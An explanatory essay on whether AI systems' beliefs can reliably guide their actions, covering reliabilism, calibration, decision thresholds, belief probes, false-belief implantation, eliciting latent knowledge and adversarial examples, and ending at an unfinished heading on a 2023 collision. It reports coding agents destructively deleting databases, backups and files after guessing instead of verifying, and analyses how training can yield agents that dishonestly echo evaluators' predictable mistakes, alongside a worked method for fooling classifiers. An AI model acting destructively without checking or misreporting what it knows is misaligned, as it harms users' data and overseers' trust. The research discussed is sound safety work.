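# Can an AI system's beliefs be a reliable basis for its behaviour?

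## What does it mean for beliefs to be a reliable basis for behaviour?

An AI system that answers a medical question, drives a car or tidies a disk acts on what it takes to be true, and some of that is false. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, examines what makes one way of forming beliefs better than another, and much of its vocabulary applies to AI systems. Here, a belief is a state of a system that represents the world as being a certain way and helps determine what the system does. The word does not imply consciousness, and whether machines have beliefs in some richer sense is a separate dispute.

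A photographer whose disk is nearly full asks a software assistant to make room. The assistant finds a large folder of last year's pictures, believes there is a copy on her backup drive, and deletes the folder. If the copy is there, she gets her space back and loses nothing, but if it isn't, she loses a year of work. The assistant runs the same command for the same reason in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether its belief about the backup is true.

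The assistant could have formed that belief in several ways. It may have looked at the backup drive and found a folder with the right name, though perhaps an empty one. It may have kept a note from March saying that backups were running. It may have reasoned that a machine with a backup program on it must have backups. The photographer may have told it so, honestly but mistakenly. Or repeated warnings about the full disk may have put it into a state that functions somewhat like urgency in a person, making it too quick to accept the convenient conclusion.

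Losses of this kind do happen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has an entry on Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that works through typed commands. The tool allegedly acted as if a missing folder existed, and its move operations overwrote all but one of the user's files. (A move command aimed at a missing folder can rename the file to the folder's name, so each new file replaces the one before.) PocketOS, a small software company, suffered a larger loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and all its backups on 24 April 2026, with a single request to its cloud provider. The assistant wrote afterwards that it had guessed instead of verifying. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database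 (and its backups)* reports that the founder put more of the blame on the provider's set-up, which kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data.

If the assistant had believed that PocketOS had backups, it would have been right until it acted. But to justify the deletion, it would have had to believe that a copy existed where the deletion could not reach it, and that was false.

### The machinery, and five routes to a belief

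The photographer's assistant is an agent built on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The model picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats. It computes these likelihoods using its weights, billions of numbers that were adjusted by training on a huge body of text and normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model takes in at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has supplied.

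A model alone only produces text. To make an agent, engineers run the model in a loop and connect it to tools. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to list or delete a folder. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context for the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists file systems and package managers among the tools of coding agents, and warns that a simple-sounding instruction like "clean the folder" can involve commands that destroy data.

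In rough outline, the photographer's request enters the context, the model writes a call that lists the disk, and the listing comes back as text. The model then writes that the pictures have a backup, followed by a call that deletes them, and the software runs it. Nothing in the loop checks the claim against the backup drive unless the model writes a call to do so or an engineer has built in a check.

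A system can form or keep beliefs through five routes to knowledge: perception, memory, reasoning, emotion and testimony. Perception, in a machine, is the input from cameras, microphones and screenshots, along with tool results that report the present state of a computer. Memory is partly what training left in the weights and partly the context and any saved notes that the agent reads back. Reasoning is the computation that leads from some beliefs to others, some of it written out in a chain of thought, the text a model produces before it answers or acts. Emotion has at most a counterpart, in internal states that shift a model's conclusions much as fear or eagerness shifts a person's. Testimony is information from others, which for an agent means users, web pages, documents and other agents. These routes overlap. For example, a model's memory is largely old testimony, because most of what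 the weights hold came from things people wrote.

### Ramsey's map and Goldman's test

The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared the simplest sort of belief to a map of the neighbouring space by which we steer. We can ask whether a belief is accurate and, separately, whether it guides behaviour, since even an accurate map doesn't help if nobody uses it. Ramsey also had an idea about what makes a belief worth acting on, which he set out in a brief discussion published posthumously in 1931 that received little attention at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he proposed that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true, the believer is certain of it, and it came from a reliable process.

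The American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed process reliabilism in a 1979 paper, "What Is Justified Belief?". In its simplest form, the theory holds that a belief is justified just when a reliable process produced it. Goldman compared processes that produce unjustified beliefs, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork, hasty generalisation and reliance on emotional attachment, with processes that produce justified ones, such as ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection. His explanation was that the first group produces a great deal of error and the second produces mostly true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, accepts that the groups differ in this way but points out that the good processes also tend to produce beliefs that fit the evidence. Evidentialists, a rival school, think this fit is what makes the beliefs justified.

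Three of the five routes are on Goldman's good list, and something close to a fourth, emotion, is on his bad list. Those lists describe people, and a route that works well for people may not work as well for a language model.

Reliability is the share of true beliefs that a process yields in a stated range of conditions. Goldman left open how high the share must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view requires well over one half but less than perfection. Goldman thought this vagueness was appropriate because "justified" is as vague in ordinary speech as "tall". That is reasonable for analysing a word, but someone about to give an agent permission to delete files wants a number, and the required share depends on the action.

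Goldman treated inference separately because reasoning starts from beliefs, and a flawless inference from a false belief can produce a false conclusion. If the photographer's agent infers from an outdated note that a backup exists, for example, the error is in the note. Goldman therefore required an inferential process to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true conclusions from true premises, and he required the starting beliefs to be justified themselves.

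Reliability also depends on the world outside the believer. Suppose two copies of the agent, with the same weights and the same context, run on two computers. On the first, the backup program runs every night. On the second, it stopped silently in June, but its icon still glows. Both copies conclude from the icon that the pictures are safe. That way of forming beliefs is reliable only on the first computer, and examining the agent wouldn't reveal the difference.

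Many philosophers find reliabilism hard to accept as an account of justification. In their best-known counterexample, an evil demon gives a woman, whom Beddor calls Renée, experiences just like those of ordinary life, but all of them false. They argue that she has as much justification as anyone for believing that there is a coffee cup in front of her. They may be right, but her beliefs are still an unreliable basis for behaviour, because if she reaches for the cup, she will find nothing there. Reliabilism therefore identifies the property that beliefs need in order to guide behaviour, whether or not it is right about justification.

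### Fallible is not the same as unreliable

All five routes err, but what is built on them may still deserve trust. A process that gets 998 cases in 1,000 right is fallible and, for most purposes, very reliable. Refusing ever to rely on a process because it sometimes errs assumes that only infallible processes are worth relying on, which hardly anyone who uses a train timetable believes. Beddor notes that most process reliabilists require less than 100 percent accuracy, and accept that a reliable process will occasionally produce a false belief.

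A stronger challenge comes from the philosophical sceptic, who argues that you have no justification for believing even that you are sitting in a chair, because you can't rule out that all your experience is a deception. The reliabilist replies that if your senses are in fact reliable, your belief is justified, whether or not you can rule out the deception. Beddor thinks this reply succeeds against anyone who claims that justification is impossible whatever the world is like. He concedes that it won't persuade the sceptic, since nothing in your experience proves that you aren't being deceived.

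The reply holds only if the processes are reliable, and the sceptic can fairly ask whether they are. This is easier to test for an agent than for the whole of human experience, because people can inspect the disk. A tester can take 1,000 occasions on which the agent concluded that a backup existed and count how often one did. The test must not rely on the process it is testing, because an agent that checks its note by rereading it learns nothing. The tester also has to decide which occasions are similar enough to the one at hand, a hard problem that needs separate treatment.

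An agent can be reliable even if nobody has measured how often it is right, but Laurence BonJour's case of Norman suggests why this isn't enough for someone deciding whether to rely on it. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think he is. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is unjustified. Even if BonJour is wrong, it would be reckless to act on Norman's word before checking his record, or to give an agent the power to delete before checking its record.

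### Three demands that come apart

Beliefs can be "good enough to act on" in at least three senses, two of which are reliability and calibration. Beliefs are reliable if they are mostly true. They are calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims a system holds with 80% confidence are true. Neither guarantees the other. An agent whose beliefs about files are true 95% of the time, but which holds them all with 99.9% confidence, is fairly reliable but badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict the result.

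A third requirement is that errors be rare where they do serious harm, and a system can meet the first two without meeting this one. Suppose an agent holds 100 beliefs at 95% confidence, and 95 of them are true. Its reliability is high and its overall calibration is exact. But suppose also that ten of the beliefs are about backups, and all five errors are among those ten. Then the agent is 95% confident but right only half the time on the one subject where mistakes destroy things.

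TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that usually succeeded but did severe damage when it failed, though the account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had a coding agent carry out eleven repair jobs on copies of his files, and ten went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent met 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case to his live files. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and cleared them out, deleting about 48,000 live files. The Decoder reports a rarer failure by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that was just as complete for the victim. In a handful of cases, the model was running with full access and no protective barrier when it mishandled the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory and wiped the directory. These cases would barely change an average over all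 the model's commands.

We therefore need to know how often a route errs, in which conditions, in which direction, and whether anyone can notice the error. Direction matters in the photographer's case because an agent that wrongly believes there is no backup makes a needless copy, while an agent that wrongly believes there is one destroys a year of pictures. Two agents could make the same number of mistakes about backups and do very different amounts of harm.

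### The action threshold

How probable must a belief be before acting on it is better than leaving things alone? A little decision theory gives the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the belief is true, *B* the benefit of acting if it is true, and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. Count doing nothing as zero. The expected value of acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Acting is the better choice when this is above zero, that is, when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

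*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the photographer would gain 1 from the freed disk space and lose 99 if her only copy were deleted, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99), or 99%. If the agent's belief that a backup exists is 95% likely to be true, deleting the folder has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99, which is −4, so the agent should leave it alone.

If the agent instead moves the folder to a cheap external disk, a mistake means she loses an irritating afternoon, counted as a loss of 4, but keeps her pictures. The threshold drops to 4/5, or 80%, and the expected value at 95% is 0.95 − 0.20, a gain of 0.75. The same belief, with the same evidence, is good enough for this act but not for the earlier one, so we can't judge whether a belief is reliable enough without knowing what someone proposes to do with it. The gap between 95% and 99% is also wider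 than it looks, because the agent must cut its errors from one in twenty to one in a hundred to close it.

The *p* in the formula has to be the chance that the belief is true, so an agent that uses its own confidence as *p* needs that confidence to be calibrated. If it is overconfident, it will go wrong. Suppose it holds the backup belief with 99.5% confidence, but only 95% of the beliefs it holds that firmly are true. Its confidence clears the threshold, so it deletes, and it loses 4 on average each time.

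Counting inaction as zero was a simplification. An agent that never acted would destroy nothing, but it would be useless, and inaction can also do harm. If the full disk will ruin tomorrow's shoot, leaving the folder alone causes a loss, *D*. Deleting it is then worthwhile if its expected value is above −*D*, which lowers the threshold to (*C* − *D*)/(*B* + *C*). If *D* is 9, the threshold is 90%, so a belief held with 95% confidence is enough to justify the deletion.

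A system can score very differently when a test also measures usefulness. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 by placing a user's changes and data in the agent's working environment and measuring whether the model could do its job without overwriting them. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 on avoidance alone, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. OpenAI says that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including data loss. The photographer can't weigh this against her 99%, because it compares two models and doesn't include a probability.

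## Do AI systems have beliefs, and how can anyone tell what they are?

The photographer has to know what her assistant believes about the backup, and how firmly, before she can compare that belief with a 99% threshold. This is easy to find out for some machines. For example, a warehouse robot that could be in any of four bays might give each a probability of 25%. Only bay 3 has a pillar. The robot's sensor reports a pillar 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. It now reports a pillar. The robot multiplies each bay's probability by the chance of getting that report there, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for bay 3 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for each of the others. These add up to 0.3, so the new probability of bay 3 is 0.225/0.3, or 75%. An engineer can read that number in the robot's memory and find the lines of code that use it to steer.

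Computer scientists have long used the word "belief" for parts of AI systems. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) lists many examples, including belief networks, in which each node represents a proposition and the links carry probabilities. It also quotes the computer scientist Don Perlis, who describes a belief as a piece of data that is true or false and that an agent can use in its reasoning. A database row recording that a backup ran on 3 March would qualify. But if the program that deletes files never reads that row, the row doesn't guide the program's behaviour.

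A language model has no database row or single weight that stands for a belief such as "the pictures have a backup". Its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, come without labels, so we have to infer what the model believes. One source of evidence is its stated beliefs, which are what it says it takes to be true in an answer or in its written reasoning. Another is its operative beliefs, which are what its behaviour shows it to be relying on. The two can differ, as they did for one model in a 2026 case that a later section describes, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produced the answer. The activations are a third source of evidence.

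### Disposition, representation or neither

Ma and Valton think something counts as a belief because of what it does. A hard drive is a hard drive whether it stores data on metal platters or silicon chips. Similarly, they suggest, believing something is largely a matter of being disposed to reason and act in ways that make sense if it is true. On this view, the photographer's assistant believes there is a backup if it answers "yes" when she asks about one, doesn't bother to make a copy, and concludes that a stolen laptop wouldn't cause her to lose the pictures. We attribute beliefs to each other in this way, without examining anyone's brain, and the approach focuses on the behaviour that could lose her a year of work.

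An AI system's beliefs are hard to infer from its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on goals. An assistant might delete a folder because it believes there is a copy, or because its training made it finish tasks and it has no view about copies. With people, economists separate beliefs from goals by offering money. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her real probability is *p*, her expected payment changes with *x* at the rate 2*p* − 2*x*, so it is highest when she announces *x* = *p*. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They also say that these models don't plan far ahead and only produce text. That description no longer fits agents that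 move and delete files. These agents give researchers more behaviour to study, but a deletion still doesn't reveal whether a belief or a goal was responsible.

A model's answers may be too inconsistent to amount to one belief. In *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), a small Llama 3 model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Under one definition of belief that the paper considers, a believer must accept everything that follows from the belief and nothing that contradicts it, so the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under a looser definition, which only requires it to mostly get the relevant consequences right. The strict definition is too demanding, because plenty of people would give the same four answers and nobody would conclude that they have no view about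 platypuses.

Herrmann and Levinstein would attribute beliefs to a language model if it internally marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks in generating text. They accept that many theories of belief don't require this, but they require it here partly for a practical reason. We know people by their behaviour and have had little access to their brains, whereas a researcher can record every number a language model computes, change some of them, and run the model again from the same starting point.

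Others deny that language models believe anything. In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Natural selection favours reproduction rather than true belief, yet humans track the truth in many matters as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next word of an encyclopaedia. Herrmann and Levinstein's argument shows only that this is possible, which is all they claim.

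A related complaint is that language models produce text without any concern for whether it is true. That is a good reason to distrust the beliefs they state, but it doesn't show that they have no beliefs. A car salesman who doesn't care whether his pitch is true still has beliefs about the car, and often knows what is wrong with it.

The objection from role-play is more fundamental. A model is trained on text by astronomers, flat-earthers and novelists, and can write in the voice of any of them. When it writes that the earth is round, it may be giving a character's opinion, and it may have no single opinion of its own. But to write a convincing liar, a model has to keep track of what the liar is hiding, so it could play many parts and still represent what is true. We can't settle by argument alone whether models do this.

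Experts disagree about whether today's language models know things. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people on the question, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. In both groups, more people thought that such models could know things in principle than that they already do. Knowledge requires more than belief, so a respondent could say no and still think that models have beliefs. Ma and Valton would accept the term "belief-like states" and think little would be lost by using it. They are right when the question is whether to let an agent delete files, because the name doesn't affect which files it deletes.

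### Four criteria for a belief

Suppose researchers find a pattern in the assistant's activations that seems to mark the sentence "there is a copy on the backup drive" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether such a pattern works as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the pattern should mostly match the truth on questions that the model ought to get right and the researchers can check. They could start with whether the folder the assistant has just listed contains any files. The pattern doesn't have to be right about the backup, since the researchers want to catch false beliefs about it. Similarly, an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language assumes that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out her views on less obvious ones. Easy questions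 are a problem, though, because truth on them correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence is consistency across related sentences. If the pattern gives "there is a copy" a probability of 95%, it should give "there is no copy" about 5%. It should give "the backup drive holds the pictures" and "the pictures are on the backup drive" the same probability. It should also be consistent for combinations, such as "there is a copy and the disk is nearly full". Researchers can test this without checking what is on the drive. But a pattern that tracked what a typical user would believe about the backup could be just as coherent.

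The researchers also need uniformity, meaning that the same way of decoding the pattern works across subjects. They can check what they decode about capital cities and folder sizes, and they want to rely on the same method for backups they can't inspect. If the model represented truth in one way for cities and in another for disks, it might still have beliefs of a sort, but the researchers couldn't infer anything about the backup from success with cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is for our convenience, and that better methods of reading models could make it easier to meet.

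Finally, the model has to use the pattern. The researchers could alter the activations so that "there is a copy" registers as false, leave everything else alone, and run the assistant again. If it now makes a copy before deleting the folder, the pattern was influencing its behaviour. If it deletes the folder as before, the pattern isn't the belief it acts on. This criterion matters most of the four to the photographer, but it is hard to test in general because researchers don't know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output.

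### How a probe works, and how early probes failed

Researchers look for such patterns with probes. A probe is a small separate program that takes in some of a model's activations and outputs a verdict, here "true" or "false". To build one, researchers run statements they know to be true or false through the model. They record the activations for the last fragment of each statement at a chosen layer, which is one stage in the model's chain of computations. This gives several thousand numbers per statement. They then fit a classifier, which usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and turns the total *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). Fitting means adjusting the weights until true statements get probabilities near one and false statements near zero. Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements it wasn't fitted to, preferably on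 other subjects.

A model with only two activations might produce (2, 1) for "Paris is in France" and (−1, 1) for "Paris is in Spain". A probe that doubles the first number, ignores the second and subtracts 1 gives totals of 3 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The probe's only input is the activations, so whatever it detects must be present in them. But it may be detecting something other than truth, such as whether the two place names often occur together.

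Something like this happened to the probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described in 2023. The probes achieved high accuracy on statements like "Penguins can fly", but the datasets contained no negated statements like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences. Guessing would score 50% on a set split evenly between true and false statements.

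Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method needed no labels saying which statements were true, so people could in principle use it on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities, *p* and *q*, should add up to one. The method looks for a probe that makes (*p* + *q* − 1)² small across many such pairs. A probe that assigned 50% to every statement would make this zero, so the method also penalises the square of the smaller probability, which pushes the probe towards a definite answer.

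Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile under negation too. They argue that too many things besides truth satisfy the equation. For instance, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like truth when one negates the sentence, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

Later work tried to meet more of the criteria at once. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, and that would still do so when statements were negated or combined. They also tested whether the model used these directions, by shifting its activations along them while it judged whether statements were true. But the direction sometimes differed even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

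### Planting a false belief

A probe's result is hard to check when nobody knows what the model already believes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a belief and testing how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others contradicted its data about recent events. A third group were subtle technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most egregious contradicted basic science, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

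The team compared three ways of planting a fact in a model. First, they put it in the instructions at the start of the conversation, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Second, they made targeted changes to the model's weights with an existing editing technique. Third, they used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on invented documents that treat the fact as true. For each fact, they generated 40,000 such documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, for about $80, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

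One of the planted facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Asking the model for the right temperature would test only its stated belief, so the team also asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team set aside ambiguous responses. Models that had learned the false fact from documents or instructions mostly used it in the code and the estimates, except where the fact was egregious. Models with edited weights used it much less. The smart oven task is the most relevant here, because writing the wrong temperature into a program is acting on a belief.

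To test how firmly the models held the planted facts, the team told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The team also had another model argue against the planted fact over four turns. Models that had the fact only from their instructions often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The planted beliefs also barely weakened when Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was told to look for contradictions and wrote up to about 1,200 fragments of reasoning. An agent with a false belief of this kind about backups might therefore reconsider at length and still delete the pictures.

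Direct questions are a poor test of belief because two models can sound equally convinced of a fact and differ in how much they use it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 40,000 documents that ranged from paraphrases of a single description to more varied texts. Variety made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents applied the fact far more often in indirect tasks. Making the documents look more credible, by attributing claims to well-known people and institutions, had no strong effect.

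The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when the team asked what was false in a text that stated it. The belief it acted on depended on the task, so it makes little sense to insist that the model either believed the law or didn't. Someone relying on that belief would have to test for it on the task in question.

The team then fitted a probe to the model's activations on 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements. When they applied it to the planted facts, it mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. It did this whether the facts came from the documents or the instructions. This casts doubt on whether a probe can tell role-play from belief, since the models that had only instructions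 often dropped the claim under pressure. The probe may have been detecting what the model was temporarily treating as true.

So the team ran a harder test. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to pick out the planted falsehoods, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject in turn. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even a probe trained to find false beliefs may therefore miss plausible ones.

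A probe may detect a difference that isn't disbelief. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and suspect the probe was partly relying on traces of this. Agreement between the probe's results and the oven code also doesn't prove that the state the probe detects produced the code. Showing that would take the kind of intervention that the criterion of use requires.

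### Getting a system to report what it knows

If probes can't yet be trusted to find a system's beliefs, perhaps developers could train the system to report them. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" describes facts that the person asking can't observe.

Suppose developers train the photographer's assistant to answer the question "is there a safe copy of these pictures?" A human evaluator looks at the folder on the backup drive and rewards the answer she thinks is correct, and in every training case she is right. An assistant that reports what it believes gets full reward if it is capable enough to be right too, but so does an assistant that predicts what the evaluator would conclude. Later, the folder looks normal but its files are unreadable, and the assistant has seen the read errors in a log.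 The honest assistant answers no. The other answers yes, because a person looking at the folder would think so, and the photographer tells it to go ahead.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the problem precise. They represent the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and give the agent a model of its own over the same variables. A truthful answer is the one that matches the world. An honest answer is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. If *Y* is the fact in question, *x* is what the agent has observed and *P* is probability in the agent's model, then the answer *y* is honest when

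*P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≥ *P*(*Y* = *y*′ | *x*) for every alternative *y*′.

If a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time and repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes, the referee is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. Rewarding true answers could therefore also produce honesty, but developers can only reward answers that an evaluator thinks are true.

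Researchers have proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Suppose an assistant is asked whether a backup exists, and the evaluator always counts a folder with the right name as a backup, even when it is empty. The assistant can then get top marks only by answering "yes" when such a folder is empty. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the assistant can't predict them.

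The impossibility theorem applies to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator. The proof constructs two goals, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. They call for the same behaviour in every training case and different behaviour only later, so no amount of feedback on the training answers can show which goal the agent has acquired.

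This is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows only that training of this kind can't guarantee an honest agent, not that it will produce a dishonest one. It depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Real training methods may favour one of them, though nobody has shown that they favour the honest one. The result about predictable mistakes is more worrying, because human evaluators do make them, but it applies to agents that are perfectly optimised for the evaluator's approval, and real systems are not. Other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. For example, the agent and the humans divide the world into the same variables, so the agent never has to explain something for which people have no concept.

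The theorem covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out feedback based on a system's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. A probe could supply that feedback, but it would have to be better than the ones that failed on statements containing the word "not". If the probe made predictable mistakes, the system could have an incentive to exploit them, as it does with a human evaluator's mistakes.

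Developers can also reduce the number of facts that are hidden from them. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The photographer can find out whether her backup works by plugging the drive into another computer and opening some of the pictures, without needing a theory of machine belief.

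## How does perception mislead AI systems?

An AI system processes what it perceives in several stages before it forms a belief, and an error can enter at any of them. Looking at a backup drive can therefore give the system a false belief about what is on it, though looking is usually better than guessing.

### From sensor to belief

A driverless car's cameras record light, and its lidar sensors measure distances by timing the return of laser pulses. Glare or a dirty lens can corrupt these signals, and they contain no information about a child hidden behind a parked van. Detection software then marks regions that seem to contain an object, but it may miss a cyclist or mark a shadow. Classification software labels each object, and may label a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. Tracking software links detections over time, so that the car records one woman walking instead of fifty separate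 women. It can lose her when a bus passes, or place her where she no longer is. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, but its estimates can be wrong because people sometimes stop, turn back or fall. Errors carry forward through these stages, so a pedestrian whom the detector missed has no label, track or predicted route.

An agent that works from screenshots goes through similar steps. Its signal is a grid of pixels, which other software may shrink before the model receives it, blurring small text. The model may then overlook a warning at the edge of the window, or mistake a greyed-out button for an active one. It may act on a screenshot taken before a dialogue box opened. It may also predict that "Sync" will copy the photographer's pictures to the backup drive, when it will delete the drive's contents to match a folder she has just emptied.

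Tool output arrives as text, which can be incomplete or easy to misread. A listing that stops after 1,000 files omits any that remain. A search that prints nothing may have found no matches or may have failed. The agent that mistook 614 Windows junctions for ordinary folders in effect made a classification error.

The causes of these errors matter because they call for different remedies. Noise is random variation in the signal, such as grain in a photograph taken at night, and averaging several readings reduces it. Ambiguity arises when an accurate signal fits more than one state of the world. An empty folder called "Backup" looks the same as a full one until someone opens it, and looking at the icon again doesn't show which it is. Distribution shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained or tested, such as when a self-driving car trained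 on dry streets drives in snow. Its test results may then be a poor guide to its error rate. Finally, someone may design an input to deceive the system. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't predict how often this will work, because the attacker looks for cases where the system fails.

### Why most alarms about rare things are false

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector looks for a person lying in the road, and 1 camera frame in 1,000 contains one. The detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm in 99% of the frames with such a person, and 99% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm in 99% of the frames without one.

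A detector checks 100,000 frames for people, and 100 of them contain a person. It raises an alarm in 99 of those 100, but also in 1% of the 99,900 frames without a person, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. False alarms outnumber true ones because so many more frames have no person in them.

A 9% chance that someone is there may still be enough to justify braking. If braking for a real person does 99 units of good and braking for nobody does 1 unit of harm, the car should brake whenever the chance is above 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. But at ten frames a second, it would brake for nobody about once every ten seconds. Engineers could set the detector to require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it would then miss more people.

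### How a tiny change can flip a classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known example a year later. Their classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they altered each pixel by a tiny amount, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though a person would still see the same panda.

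They attributed this to the large number of inputs. Consider a classifier that works like the probes described earlier but takes in 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, roughly as many as a small colour photograph contains. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the weighted total *s* is −5 for a picture of a panda, the classifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), or about 0.7%.

An attacker now raises every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every number with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.0001 to the total, so all 150,000 together add 15. The total becomes 10, and the classifier is more than 99.99% confident that the panda is a gibbon. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.04, so a classifier can cope with noise and still fail against an attacker. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that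 real classifiers, though more complicated, behave enough like this one for the same attack to work. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can often design the change on a different model, because the same change tends to fool both.

Developers can defend a classifier by training it on altered pictures, which helps but leaves many errors. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly labelled 74% of small test pictures under a standard attack, on a set where good classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. They predicted that larger models and more training would slowly raise accuracy to about 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on such pictures, because some of the alterations change what a picture shows. Greater size alone is therefore unlikely to have solved the problem for the models of 2026. These tests also restrict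 the attacker to tiny changes, whereas someone attacking a screen-reading agent can display a fake message that the backup is complete.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

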